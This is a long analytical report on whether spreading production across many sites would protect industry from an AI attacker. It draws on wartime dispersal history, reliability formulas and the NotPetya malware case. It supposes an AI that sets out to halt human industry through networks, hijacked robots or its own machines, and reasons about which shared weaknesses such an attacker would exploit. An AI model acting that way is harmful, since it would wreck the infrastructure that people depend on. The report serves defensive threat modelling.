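# Would dispersing industry protect it from an AI attacker? Digital and physical reach compared

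## What does dispersal protect against, and what is an attacker's reach?

Dispersing industry means splitting production among many separate sites so that no single strike stops much of it. Countries have long used it to protect against air attack. Germany scattered factories under Allied bombing in the Second World War, and the United States made dispersal national policy once it began to fear atomic bombs. The Soviet Union had moved many of its factories east in 1941, mainly to keep them from the advancing German army. In each case, the enemy had to bring its force to every place it wanted to stop, and it could get only so far or strike only so often. An artificial intelligence (AI) that set out to stop human industry might not face these limits, or might face quite different ones. How much dispersal would still protect industry depends on what limits, if any, the AI faces.

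### Dispersal and its neighbours

US President Harry Truman (1951), in *Statement of Policy on Industrial Dispersion*, told federal departments that dense clusters of plants invited attack and that plants spread further apart would better survive an atomic bomb. He also thought a strong air attack could probably get through any defence. Dispersal is meant for that situation, because it limits the damage from a strike but does nothing to stop one. Truman admitted that industrial centres owe part of their efficiency to concentration, and that breaking them up might make the remedy "worse than the ill". The government therefore left old plants where they were and used defence contracts, emergency loans and allocations of scarce building materials to influence where new ones were built.

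Relocation is a different defence from dispersal, though people often confuse them. It means moving production to a place the attacker cannot strike. In 1951, critics accused the government of planning to move industry and labour from one part of the country to another. Truman replied that the programme moved no existing plants and only encouraged builders to space new defence plants a few miles apart, around Detroit or Pittsburgh as readily as anywhere else (*The President's News Conference*, 1951, Truman Library). Soviet bombers could reach a plant just outside Detroit as easily as one in the middle of the city, so spacing protected plants only by making one bomb less likely to destroy both.

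Planners based the spacing of a few miles on the weapon's reach. They estimated that a plutonium bomb did its major damage within about three miles, and some put the figure at ten for a hydrogen bomb, which nobody had yet exploded. Two plants eight miles apart are separate targets for the smaller bomb, because no point lies within three miles of both. They may be a single target for the larger bomb, which could fall between them and damage both. Two sites are separate if one strike cannot stop both, so whether a given distance separates them depends on the strike.

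Military planners distinguish dispersal from several other defences. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations*, a doctrine manual, lists hardening, redundancy and dispersal as distinct ways to make a target less vulnerable, puts concealment among the measures that interfere with an enemy's aim, and treats recovery after an attack as a separate task. RAND's *Operational Imperative*, a paper on air bases from the American research organisation, gives much the same list and describes a plan to fly from clusters of sites instead of a few very large airfields. The same terms apply to factories. Hardening means thick walls or deep cellars, so that a hit does less damage. Concealment makes the site hard to find. Duplication, which soldiers call redundancy, means having more than one of something. It is the easiest to mistake for dispersal because the two often occur together, but a factory can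 have either without the other. Two presses side by side in one hall are duplicated but not dispersed, while a factory with its only foundry, machine shop and assembly line in three different towns is dispersed without any duplication.

### An AI as the attacker

The means available to an AI trying to stop human industry could vary widely, whether it acted on its own or on the orders of a hostile government. Three cases cover most of the possibilities.

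A network-only attacker is an AI that can affect the world only by sending data to connected computers. Its reach can still be physical, because some of those computers are operational technology, the computers and controllers that run equipment such as pumps, furnaces and power stations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats a robotic body as one channel of influence beside software, networks, organisations and human operators, and concludes that an AI could have consequential influence without one. It adds that the physical consequences depend on which actions the AI's interfaces permit, and cautions that experiments with tool-using language models do not establish that such models can reliably operate critical infrastructure. A factory's own equipment and safeguards therefore limit the damage that data alone can do to it.

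An attacker with hijacked machines has taken over robots, vehicles, drones or plant equipment that others own. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an AI-enabled adversary. They compare the danger to an insider threat, meaning harm done by someone already trusted inside the building. The comparison is apt because the attacker's reach depends on how many machines are already near the factory and what they are strong or nimble enough to do, not on how far away the attacker is.

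Vermeer and colleagues sensibly exclude from their study the robot forces that an enemy nation might build for itself. An AI's own machines are drones and robots that it commands as its own force and that people cannot recall or switch off remotely. Hijacked robots still have owners, who may be able to send a corrected update or stop charging the batteries, and an AI can hijack only as many as people have built and sold.

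Drones wear out, so an AI attacker that uses them needs a supply of parts. If those parts come from human factories, attacking industry would threaten its own supply. It could end that dependence only with machines that mine, build, power and repair what they need without human labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how something like this might come about. AI and dexterous robots would replace almost all skilled human labour, until the material economy could extract its own materials, assemble its own robots and build its own factories and power plants. In the earlier stages, AIs would supply the designs and manage people who did the physical work.

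So the three cases are points on a scale, and an attacker could fall well between them. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) is about machine industry in space, but its observation that an AI's dependence on human-controlled resources is "neither binary nor permanent" also applies on Earth. An AI might start with only data, then gain the use of some delivery drones, and later have a workshop that people supply without knowing who it is for. Each step would require capabilities that the previous one did not.

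### The argument in premises

Whether dispersal would protect industry from such an attacker comes down to a short argument:

1. Dispersal works by giving the attacker more separate targets than it can hit before the defender repairs them.
2. Bombers could hit only a few places at a time, so a country could split its production among more sites than they could deal with.
3. An AI's limits depend on how it acts: through data, through other people's machines or through its own.
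4. Therefore the kind of reach an AI has decides whether dispersal works against it.

The claim about how dispersal works is close to true by definition. The claim about bombers is a historical generalisation that fits some air forces in some years and fits others poorly. The argument depends mostly on the claim that an AI's limits vary with its means of action. Software can copy itself easily, which removes the limit on the number of attempts. This does not let an AI be everywhere at once, because copying does not put the same flaw into every factory or stop an engineer from restarting a pump by hand. The conclusion also assumes that the attacker uses the reach it has. If an AI could stop every plant in a country but had some reason not to, the plants would keep running whether or not they were dispersed.

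Reach here means what an attacker can hit, measured by range, number of strikes, shared weaknesses and repair time. Each has a simple formula, which makes it easier to see which of them each defence affects.

### The four parts of reach

If a share $f$ of a country's capacity is within an attacker's range, the remaining share, $1 - f$, is safe however many strikes the attacker has. Relocation protects industry by lowering $f$, but dispersal lowers $f$ only if some of the new sites happen to fall outside that range. A bomber's range is measured in miles from its airfield. A network-only attacker can reach any equipment that takes instructions from a connected computer, so it can strike a networked furnace on another continent but not a furnace with hand-operated valves next door to its own data centre.

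Inside the boundary, the number of strikes begins to count. Suppose there are $n$ equal sites and the attacker makes $m$ strikes, each at a site it picks at random, and each destroying the site it falls on with probability $k$. Any given strike has one chance in $n$ of falling on a particular site, and so destroys it with probability $k/n$. The site survives that strike with probability $1 - k/n$, and survives all of them with that probability multiplied by itself $m$ times. Since the sites are equal, this is also the share of output that the defender can expect to keep:

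$$(1 - k/n)^m$$

The formula comes from military operations research. In *Foundations of the General Theory of Volley Fire*, Helmbold (1992) traces it to Dixon's 1953 study of interceptor aircraft attacking a formation of bombers.

The numbers below are the expected surviving output when $k$ is 0.5, meaning that half of all strikes succeed. They are illustrative and do not describe any real factory or weapon.

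| Sites | 10 strikes | 100 strikes | 1,000 strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 100 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

Dispersal is a very good defence against ten strikes. A single site is almost certainly lost, but ten sites keep 60% of their output and a hundred keep 95%. Against a thousand strikes, the same hundred sites keep only 0.7%. The percentages repeat along the diagonals because the result depends almost entirely on the ratio of strikes to sites. A defender who faces ten times as many strikes therefore needs about ten times as many sites to keep the same share of output. If a new site costs more than a new strike, the defender cannot keep up. Hardening also helps by lowering $k$, and halving $k$ does about as much good as doubling the number of sites.

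The table's reliability depends mostly on the assumption that aim is random. Helmbold's conditions are that the weapons choose their targets independently and with equal chances, and that they all fire without adjusting to the damage already done, which is what makes the attack a "volley". A related formula for the fraction of casualties from fire into an area has the same weakness. Helmbold (1970), in *Derivations of the Formula f = 1*, found that it needs uniform and independent fire, and that its errors can be fairly large in the many practical cases that do not meet these conditions.

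Knowing which sites still run greatly helps an attacker with many strikes but makes little difference to one with few. With 200 strikes on 100 sites and $k$ still at 0.5, random aim leaves about 37% of output, because many strikes hit sites that are already destroyed. An attacker that can aim each new strike at a site that still runs leaves only about 3%. With ten strikes on the same 100 sites, 95% survives either way. Concealment therefore becomes more valuable as the attacker gets stronger, because it keeps the attacker's aim close to random.

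All this treats the sites as separate targets, and distance alone does not make them so. A shared weakness is a flaw or dependency common to many sites, so that one attack can stop them all. Let $p$ be the probability that an attacker stops a given site, and let $b$ be the share of that risk that comes from causes common to every site. The common causes stop everything at once with probability $bp$. The other causes stop a given site with probability $(1-b)p$, and stop all $n$ sites by coincidence with that probability raised to the power $n$. The chance that every site stops is then

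$$bp + ((1-b)p)^n$$

Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* divides each component's failure rate into a part that belongs to that component alone and a part from a shared cause that takes down the whole group. Beta is the shared part divided by the total rate. Adding the two probabilities double-counts the cases in which both events happen, but the error is too small to change the figures here.

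If $p$ is 0.3 and $b$ is 0.1, one site has a 30% chance of stopping, two have a 10% chance of both stopping, and three have a 5% chance of all stopping. Adding more sites helps little after that, because the chance can't fall below $bp$, which is 3%. Without any common cause, ten sites would all stop about six times in a million. Making a tenth of the risk common raises that roughly five thousandfold. Zio (2025) likewise argues in lecture notes on industrial safety that modern technical systems fail despite being highly redundant, because dependent failures defeat the redundancy, and that analysts who ignore these failures grossly underestimate the risk.

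The example's figure of a tenth is at the top of the usual range for accidents. Rausand reports that a checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, gives beta values between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units of a safety system and between 1% and 10% for its sensors and final elements, such as valves. A deliberate attacker would look for the flaw that every plant has in common, so the share of risk common to all sites could be higher. If it were half, the floor would rise from 3% to 15%, and even the third site would add almost nothing. Accident records cannot show how high that share would go against an intelligent opponent, but it matters more to the case for dispersal than the number of sites does.

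For a defender, the most useful part of the model is Rausand's list of what couples failures together. Its ten entries include the same design, hardware, software, maintenance staff, procedures and physical location. Dispersal removes the shared location and some of the shared environment, but leaves the other factors unchanged. That is nearly enough against a bomb, because the damage doesn't depend on whose software a factory runs, but it may be close to no defence against an attack through software. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to software failures that hit several parts of a digital control system at once.

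The model is crude in two respects. First, it allows only one site to fail or all of them, so it cannot represent an attack that stops forty plants in a hundred, which may well be the more common outcome. Second, Rausand points out that lowering beta while holding the total failure rate constant raises the independent failure rate, as though patching a shared flaw created new flaws at individual sites. In practice the patch should lower $p$ as well, and anyone who uses the formula to compare defences has to make that adjustment separately.

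Repair time is the part of reach that discussions of attack most often leave out. Suppose a site suffers successful attacks at a rate $a$ for each day that it runs, and each one puts it out of action for $r$ days. It runs on average for $1/a$ days, stops for $r$ days, and starts again. The share of time it runs is

$$1/(1 + ar)$$

The total harm depends only on the number of stoppages multiplied by the length of each. Ten one-day stoppages do as much harm as one ten-day stoppage, so an attacker that can only shut facilities down repeatedly may do as much harm as one that blows them up.

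Dispersal protects industry by reducing how often each site is attacked. If an enemy makes one successful strike a week and plants take ten weeks to rebuild, a single site averages 9% of its normal output. Spreading the same strikes over ten sites raises each site's output to 50% of normal, and spreading them over a hundred raises it to 91%. Cutting the repair time from ten weeks to one would help the single site as much as splitting it into ten, and might be cheaper. However, if one attack stops every site at once, each site suffers the full attack rate. Splitting production then gains nothing, and faster repair is the only change in the formula that would still help the defender.

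The weak assumption here is that $r$ stays constant. Repair crews and spare parts are limited, and a hundred plants that stop in the same week will wait for the same few specialists. Vermeer and colleagues add that the trained people needed to restore damaged infrastructure may be scarce if robots have by then taken over much of the work. If those robots are the ones hijacked, the attack would lengthen the repair as well as cause the damage.

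### Copies and chains

The formulas so far assume that each site makes the finished product by itself. In this arrangement, called parallel dispersal, losing one site removes only that site's share of output. Much real dispersal is serial, meaning that the stages of production are in different places and every stage must work for any finished product to come out. If ten necessary stages each work 95% of the time and fail independently, all ten work together only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$).

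Serial dispersal fares even worse under attack than this suggests. In the earlier example of ten random strikes, each with a 50% chance of success, an undivided factory has a 0.1% chance of surviving. If the factory is split into ten necessary stages in ten towns, production continues only if all ten strikes fail, so the chance is still 0.1%. A hundred stages in a hundred towns would do no better. A small workshop may be quicker to rebuild than a large plant, and stocks of half-finished parts let the later stages carry on for a while, but every split adds a road or railway line that was not necessary before.

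Duplicate workshops make a production chain more reliable, by an amount that depends on how they are arranged. Two complete ten-stage chains, each working 60% of the time, give an 84% chance that at least one is running. The same twenty workshops do better if parts can pass freely between them, so that either foundry can supply either machine shop. Each stage then fails only when both of its workshops fail, and the whole system works 97.5% of the time. But to exchange parts freely, the workshops must build to the same drawings, and probably use the same machines and software, all of which Rausand lists as reasons sites fail together. The arrangement that best protects a dispersed industry against bombs therefore also gives an attacker on the network more shared flaws to exploit.

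Few industries are purely parallel or purely serial. They usually have many similar sites that depend on a few chokepoints, which are sites or links that many others need and that cannot be duplicated quickly. If a hundred assembly plants all buy one kind of bearing from the same factory, an attacker who knows this can disrupt all of them by attacking that factory.

Dispersal protects less once we drop the assumptions that sites are equal and strikes are random. Suppose one of ten sites makes half the output and the other nine share the rest equally. Ten random strikes would still leave an expected 60% of output, the same as if the sites were equal. But an attacker that knows the layout can send three strikes at the large site and one at each of seven small ones, which reduces expected output to 37%. If the small sites also need something that only the large one makes, three strikes on the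 large site have a seven-in-eight chance of stopping all production.

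## Why did moving and scattering factories work in past wars, and when did it fail?

The argument for dispersal assumes that bombers could hit only a few places at a time, but distance protected some factories instead. The Soviet Union saved much of its arms industry in 1941 and 1942 by moving it out of range, where the number of strikes the Germans could make hardly mattered. By 1944 Germany had no safe region left and depended on having more sites than the Allies could find and bomb. The United States adopted dispersal as national policy in 1951, when the Soviet Union had few atomic bombs, and lost interest as the bombs grew larger and more numerous.

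### The Soviet move east

When Germany invaded in June 1941, much of the Soviet arms industry lay in the path of its army. Planners had kept building arms plants in the west and south because suppliers were already there and the plants could start work sooner (Harrison 1994, *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II*). The government had no usable plan for moving them, which Edwards, in *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943*, attributes to Stalin's fear that planning an evacuation would encourage defeatism. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance*, military planners had picked out border factories to move beyond bomber range, but they expected the army to stop an invader at the frontier and had not allowed for the loss of whole regions. Three senior officials therefore improvised the evacuation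 while the front was collapsing.

By Edwards's count, the Soviet evacuation moved 1,523 large defence enterprises. It came in two waves, from late June to December 1941 and again in the summer and autumn of 1942. Trains took machinery, materials and staff to the Urals, western Siberia and Central Asia. Troop trains going the other way had priority, so evacuation trains sometimes waited on sidings for days. At some new sites, workers installed machines before the factory had walls. Regional archives show that 329 enterprises, or parts of them, restarted in the southern Urals alone, many more than historians had assumed.

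German bombers could not reach the factories moved to the Urals. Chelyabinsk, the centre of tank production in the southern Urals, was about 1,000 miles from the German airfields around Orel, south of Moscow, and the twin-engined bombers that made up most of the German force could not fly that far and return. Germany was partly responsible for this limit. Hoeffding (1970), in *German Air Attacks Against Industry and Railroads in Russia, 1941-1945*, traces it to a lack of interest in strategic bombing before the war and to the priority that air commanders gave to supporting the army. Germany had too few bombers, and they were the wrong kind. Its commanders were slow to choose a target, and then sent what remained of the strategic force against railways, which Hoeffding calls "the wrong target at the wrong time". If Germany had built long-range bombers in the 1930s, it might have been able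 to attack the Urals.

Moving its factories greatly reduced the Soviet Union's output. Harrison cites an official report that industrial production at the end of 1941 was half its pre-war level and that daily rail shipments had fallen to about a third. Factories had almost stopped making ball bearings, cable and rolled non-ferrous metal. The evacuation caused only part of this decline. Germany had also occupied some of the country's main industrial regions, and the civilian economy that supplied the arms plants was failing. Arms production dipped only briefly. In the third quarter of 1941 it ran at two or three times the rate of the first quarter, because plants worked longer hours and used their reserve capacity. Output of aircraft, shells and the heavier tanks then fell late in the year, but arms production as a whole began to rise again in 1942.

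By 1942 the share of aircraft factories east of the Urals had risen from 7% to 77%, and the Soviet air force was receiving more than 2,100 aircraft a month, up from fewer than 900. The whole relocation was complete by early 1943, about a year and a half after it began. But the interior did not have enough workers, housing, power or transport for the plants that arrived, and Harrison argues that rescuing the arms industry made matters worse for the economy as a whole, which shrank by at least two-fifths between 1940 and 1942. Many evacuees died of hunger and exposure.

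Once the plants were in the east, though, they were safe. A CIA intelligence note (1949) reports that the evacuated plants had stayed at their wartime sites, apart from some makers of fine instruments. Relocation had also left Soviet industry more dispersed. Before the war, two factories in Moscow made nearly all the country's ball bearings, but by 1949 Moscow's share was 53%, and most of the bearing factories were elsewhere.

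The car works at Gorky, now Nizhny Novgorod, shows what could happen to a plant that stayed within bomber range. The works, which also built light tanks, stood on the Volga about 400 miles from the airfields around Orel. German bombers attacked the city on seven nights in June 1943 and burned down much of the plant. History of War's review of *Hitler's Strategic Bombing Offensive on the Eastern Front*, by Dmitry Degtev and Dmitry Zubov, counts the Volga campaign among the most effective German campaigns against Soviet industry. The campaign lasted only a month because the German command needed the bombers for its offensive at Kursk.

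Soviet workers rebuilt the plant in about four months. If equally damaging raids had followed each month of restored production, the plant would have run for only one month in five. Distance did not protect Gorky, which recovered because repair was quick and because Germany had few bombers and another use for them. The campaign is some evidence that the plants in the Urals would have suffered badly if German bombers had been able to reach them. German reports are a poor guide to how badly, since one claimed that hundreds of T-34 tanks had been destroyed on the production line of a factory that did not build them.

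### Germany scatters its aircraft industry

German manufacturers also tried to move out of range, but the range of Allied bombers grew faster than they expected. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947), based on plant visits, interviews with managers and German production records, describes two cases. After British raids on Bremen in 1940 and 1941, the aircraft maker Focke-Wulf moved production to four towns further east, including Marienburg in East Prussia. In October 1943 American bombers flew their longest raid up to that time and wrecked the Marienburg plant. Willy Messerschmitt, the head of another aircraft firm, believed until 1943 that his main plants in southern Germany were out of reach.

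In 1943, American bombers could reach factories deep in Germany, but only with heavy losses. On 14 October they lost 60 bombers in a raid on the ball-bearing town of Schweinfurt, about a fifth of the force sent. The Americans then stopped flying beyond the range of their fighter escorts until longer-range fighters arrived. In February 1944, escorts went all the way to targets deep in Germany. An attacker's useful range is therefore how far it can strike with losses it can bear, which may be much shorter than how far it can fly.

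With no safe region left, Germany dispersed its factories. The Air Ministry had completed a plan in 1942, but the High Command thought it too defensive and manufacturers objected to the cost. The general order came only in February 1944. Otto Saur, who ran the emergency staff for fighter production, planned to break up the 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones, and had reached about 300 when the war ended. Horace Gilbert, who had worked on the Survey, writes in *The Air Offensive Against Germany* (1946) that the plants moved to 329 sites in March and April 1944 alone. Engine makers spread from about 51 plants to 249 between April and August.

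These numbers were large compared with the number of attacks. The Survey counted 121 attacks on airframe and engine plants by the American air forces in Britain and Italy between April 1943 and May 1944, or about three for every two of the original plants. Spread over the roughly 550 sites that Germany eventually had, 121 attacks would have meant about one for every four or five sites. Most attacks were also inaccurate. The Survey's general summary, which the US Air Force's university press reprinted in *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987), found that only about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

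Saur's plan called for several sources for each part and subassembly, so losing one workshop did not have to stop the assembly line. When bombs destroyed Focke-Wulf's only source of tail assemblies at Posen in May 1944, a committee sent it identical ones from the reserves of two other firms that built the same fighter. The parts matched because every firm made them on jigs, the frames that hold pieces in place during assembly, and checked those jigs against a common master. This shared design made the industry more resilient because bombing one workshop did not damage others that built the same part.

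Many of the new sites were also hard to find. Messerschmitt built small wooden factories in forests beside the motorway, painted their roofs green and used the road as a runway. One near Augsburg had 21 buildings and 845 workers. Allied photographs showed aircraft along the road, and fighters destroyed many of them there, but nobody located the factories. They were cheap as well. Messerschmitt estimated that one forest plant cost 700,000 marks and took two months to build, while a smaller underground plant had cost over four million marks and was unfinished after ten months.

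According to the Survey, Allied intelligence predicted that Germany would build 22,440 aircraft in 1944, but German records show deliveries of 39,807. The Survey says that intelligence got worse once the industry had dispersed, but hidden factories can explain only part of the error. Dispersal was still under way for much of the first half of 1944, when the Allies estimated that Germany was building 655 single-engined fighters a month and it was building 1,581. The Allies also misjudged repair time, because analysts overrated the damage they saw in photographs. A factory could lose its roof and walls while the heavy machine tools under the rubble needed only cleaning and new electrical parts.

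German aircraft production rose because of spare capacity and earlier orders, not dispersal. Before 1944 most plants had worked a single shift and used half their capacity or less, so managers could replace a bombed line by running another for longer. The government had ordered a large increase in production in the autumn of 1943, and the parts for it were already moving through the supply chain. Gilbert reports that output of single-engined fighters rose by 30% in March 1944, straight after the heaviest raids, and had trebled by September. An industry without this spare capacity would have had much more difficulty absorbing both the bombing and the move.

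Bombing still reduced Germany's aircraft production by about 18,000 between July 1943 and December 1944, when it reported building 53,000. The Survey attributed about half of the loss to the destruction of airframe plants and half to dispersal and the resulting inefficiency. A dispersed plant needed perhaps 20% more workers for transport, inspection and handling. There were too few experienced supervisors for all the sites, and toolmakers became a bottleneck because they had to equip hundreds of branch plants. Moving engine production into tunnels at Nordhausen set the aircraft maker Junkers back by three months.

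These estimates are rough. The Survey calculated the total loss by subtracting actual production from planned production, which assumes that Germany would have met its plans without the bombing. The head of the industry's main committee said it would have, but the Survey complained that every senior German it questioned was trying to escape blame. Dividing the loss in half between the two causes also requires judgement, because both could affect the same factory.

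The Survey nevertheless thought that Germany would probably have lost at least as many aircraft if it had not dispersed. Germany lost about 9,000 aircraft to dispersal, so dispersing was worthwhile if it kept direct losses from doubling. This is plausible. The early raids did heavy damage because the plants were still concentrated, and the Allies had far more bombs to drop later on. The British alone dropped 676,000 tons in 1944, up from 46,000 in 1941. However, the Allies began to turn from aircraft plants to oil in the spring of 1944, so the plants might have been bombed less even if they had not moved. The Survey also found that scattering had made the plants much poorer targets, which may have helped persuade the Allies to leave them alone.

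Yet the Survey also concluded that "dispersal defeated itself". Parts of one aircraft now came from workshops that could be several hundred miles apart, and they had to travel on railways and roads that the Allies were also bombing. Output per worker fell after July 1944, mainly because materials and parts no longer arrived. By the end of the year the assembly plants were hard to damage directly, but they could not get engines or subassemblies.

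Gilbert thought the strategic bombing of transport was less successful than this suggests. Repair crews cleared railway yards quickly, and Germany ran more than a thousand trains through badly bombed yards to prepare its Ardennes offensive of December 1944, though it sacrificed civilian goods traffic to do so. The two accounts are compatible, because a damaged railway that can still carry an army may have no room left for aircraft wings.

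The engine maker Daimler-Benz also had trouble after moving production of crankshafts and other engine parts into a gypsum mine near Heidelberg. In March 1945 bombers attacked a nearby railway bridge and damaged the power cables, main waterworks and access road, but did no serious damage inside the tunnels. The firm's managers concluded that such a plant was hopeless unless it had its own power, water, forge, foundry and assembly line. By then Germany was trying to bring its scattered production back together in tunnels and huge concrete bunkers, but it finished none of them in time.

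Attacks on a chokepoint did not always work either, because production stops only if the chokepoint stays shut for longer than stocks and substitutes last. The raids on Schweinfurt cut ball-bearing production heavily, but aircraft makers had full stores, designers found ways to use fewer bearings, and undamaged factories made more, so the shortage never held up aircraft production. With hindsight, the Survey thought that forges making crankshafts or the few foundries casting parts for jet engines would have been better targets. Gilbert thought the Allies should have attacked power stations, because the grid could not replace much lost supply.

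### Atomic bombs change the sum

Long-range bombers were about to end the protection that distance had given the Soviet Union in 1941. Within weeks of the destruction of Hiroshima, American air planners estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to stop Soviet industry. Their study, kept in the American bomb project's file *Stockpile, Storage, and Military Characteristics* (Manhattan Engineer District, 1945), listed 66 cities that made 95% of Soviet aircraft, 97% of tanks and 88% of trucks. The list included Novosibirsk and Tashkent, which had been far out of Germany's reach. The B-29 bomber could reach the important Soviet centres from bases in Europe and Asia, and the B-36, then in development, would be able to reach any part of the country from Alaska.

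Before the war, Germany had spread the buildings of a typical aircraft plant over 30 or 40 acres so that one bomb would not wreck them all. The planners expected one atomic bomb to destroy about four square miles, enough to hold more than sixty such plants, so spacing on that scale would be useless against it. They also thought that three well-placed bombs would throw a modern city of any size into chaos, so scattering workshops around a city would not have helped much more.

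The planners allowed three bombs each for ten of the fifteen most important cities, two each for four more and one for the last, a total of 39. For all 66 cities they wanted 204. They added twenty bombs to each total for enemy bases and for cutting off a battlefield. They assumed that defenders would shoot down 35% of the bombers and that about a quarter of the remaining bombs would miss, leaving only 48% effective. They therefore asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. The bomb project's office replied that these numbers were excessive, because each bomb damaged a larger area than the planners supposed and a city could stop being useful well before all of it was flattened.

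These numbers are small compared with the hundreds of thousands of tons of bombs dropped on Germany, but in 1945 no one had nearly that many atomic bombs. The planners noted that the bombs were very expensive and could not be mass-produced. An attacker with so few has to choose its targets carefully, and it needs another bomb for each separate target. The Soviet Union was still roughly in this position in 1951, two years after its first atomic test, which explains why the Truman administration thought it worthwhile to put a few miles between new factories.

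Hydrogen bombs made those few miles almost useless as protection. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the bomb's power. The first American hydrogen device, exploded in November 1952, was about 500 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, so its damage reached about eight times as far. If the smaller bomb did its major damage within three miles, the larger would do so within about 24, more than twice what some planners had guessed in 1951. Two plants would have to be about 48 miles apart to count as separate targets, which is too far to draw on the same workers and suppliers.

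The area of damage grew even faster, to about 63 times that of the earlier bomb. By the planners' measure, one bomb would now damage about 250 square miles, more than twice the 110 they gave for Moscow, the largest city on their list. One bomb would be enough for each of the 66 cities, so the total needed would fall from 204 to 66, before any allowance for losses. In March 1954, an American test in the Pacific also spread dangerous radioactive fallout over thousands of square miles. A factory far outside the blast might be undamaged but still have to close because nobody could safely work there.

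Long-range missiles then removed most of the remaining limits on attackers. In 1945 the planners had been reassured that any base within 2,000 miles of important American targets would be on American or friendly territory. The Soviet Union tested a missile with intercontinental range in 1957, and no one could reliably shoot one down, so an attacker no longer had to expect to lose a third of its force, as it would with bombers. By 1960 the Soviet Union had well over a thousand nuclear warheads, and the United States would have needed a similar number of widely separated industrial centres to restore the odds of 1951.

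The American dispersal policy influenced only new plants, so even in good conditions it would have taken decades to change where the country's industry was located. Critics who feared that it would move industry between regions had failed to stop it in 1951, which suggests that the new weapons did more to end it than their opposition did. As spacing factories apart lost its value, Washington came to rely on deterrence, the threat to strike back at any attacker.

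Dispersal remained in use where it still forced an attacker to use more weapons. From the early 1960s the United States put its Minuteman missiles in hardened silos several miles apart, so that a single warhead could not destroy two of them. Unlike most factories, a silo can do its job without a workforce or railway line, and it holds a weapon about as valuable as the one an enemy would have to use against it.

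### What carries over to other attackers

Distance protected factories most completely in these cases, but only until the attacker's range increased. Focke-Wulf's move to Marienburg protected it for about two years. The Soviet Union took a year and a half to move its industry, and American planners were listing its eastern cities as targets just over four years after the German invasion. Relocation is therefore worthwhile only if the defender can finish it well before the attacker extends its reach.

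Spreading industry across many sites worked when the attacker had few strikes available, whether heavy raids in 1944 or atomic bombs in 1951. It stopped working when each strike covered more ground and the number of strikes grew faster than the defender could build new sites. Germany and the United States started from very different positions. Germany already had twice the aircraft factories it needed and could force workers to move, yet it managed fewer than half of the sites it planned. A peacetime government that has to persuade private firms should expect to achieve less.

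Scattered production also depended more on the links between sites. Germany broke its plants into pieces that needed one another every day. The Soviet Union mostly moved whole plants, with their staff, and the unreliable wartime economy then forced them to make more of their own tools, components and building materials, and even to grow food. This was wasteful, but a plant that makes most of what it needs can keep working when the railway is slow. For a defender who expects attacks on transport or power, a few fairly self-sufficient sites may be better than many specialised ones.

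We can learn very little from bombing about shared weaknesses in design. German firms built the same fighters to the same master jigs, but the Allies had no weapon that could exploit a flaw in those jigs to stop production at every plant.

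## Does scattering factories help against an AI that can act only through networks?

Modern factories share software, suppliers and remote-access services. An attacker on a network, unlike a bomber, can exploit flaws in what they share, so it may be able to attack two plants on different continents at once if they run on the same systems. It would have to attack two neighbouring plants separately if they had nothing in common.

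### What one more site costs the attacker

Distance protected the factories in the Urals from bombers. But data crosses an ocean in a fraction of a second at almost no cost, so moving a connected plant further away does nothing to protect it from a network attack. Having more sites might still help, but only if each one adds a lot of work for the attacker.

Suppose an attacker needs $F$ hours to learn how to disrupt a particular set-up, meaning a combination of equipment, software and settings, and another $c$ hours for each site that uses it. The number of hours it needs to disrupt $n$ such sites is

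$$F + nc$$

A bomber force spends most of its effort on $nc$ because every target needs its own raid, but a network-only attacker may spend most of its effort on $F$. If $F$ is 1,000 hours and $c$ is 1 hour, attacking ten sites takes 1,010 hours and attacking a hundred takes 1,100, so building ninety more factories adds only 9% to the attacker's work. If all hundred had different set-ups, the attacker would have to start afresh at each one and would need 100,100 hours.

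These figures are invented, and nobody has good real ones. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by up to a factor of a million. But the attacks of the past decade show that some companies got little extra protection from having many sites.

### Companies with sites around the world

On 27 June 2017, the destructive malware NotPetya spread from Ukraine. It started in a Ukrainian accounting program and moved through the internal networks of companies that used the program, wherever their offices were. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) attributes the attack to Russian military intelligence and puts the losses of just three of the victims at nearly $1 billion.

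The Danish shipping group Maersk was among the worst hit. Its *2017 Annual Report* describes a container business spread across more than 130 countries. According to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk*, NotPetya disrupted 17 of Maersk's port terminals and stopped or badly slowed cargo handling in places as far apart as Rotterdam, Los Angeles and Nhava Sheva, near Mumbai.

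Maersk had even dispersed some of its backups. The journalist Andy Greenberg reports in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) that the company kept about 150 synchronised copies of the directory that controlled access to its network, so that losing a few would not matter. NotPetya wiped every copy except one in Ghana, which happened to be offline because of a power cut.

Maersk still recovered quickly. Its chairman said that staff reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job that would normally take six months, and that volume fell by only 20% in the meantime (Supply Chain Dive). The ships, cranes and containers were undamaged, so people could keep much of the cargo moving. The company put its loss at $250–300 million (FreshPlaza, *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*), about 1% of that year's revenue.

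Some smaller victims were slower to recover. Heritage Valley, an American health system with two hospitals and 78 smaller sites, lost its most important clinical systems for about a week and its administrative ones for almost a month, as the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges Russian GRU hackers for global malware campaigns* reports. Being spread across 80 sites in one region did not protect it, just as operating in 130 countries had not protected Maersk.

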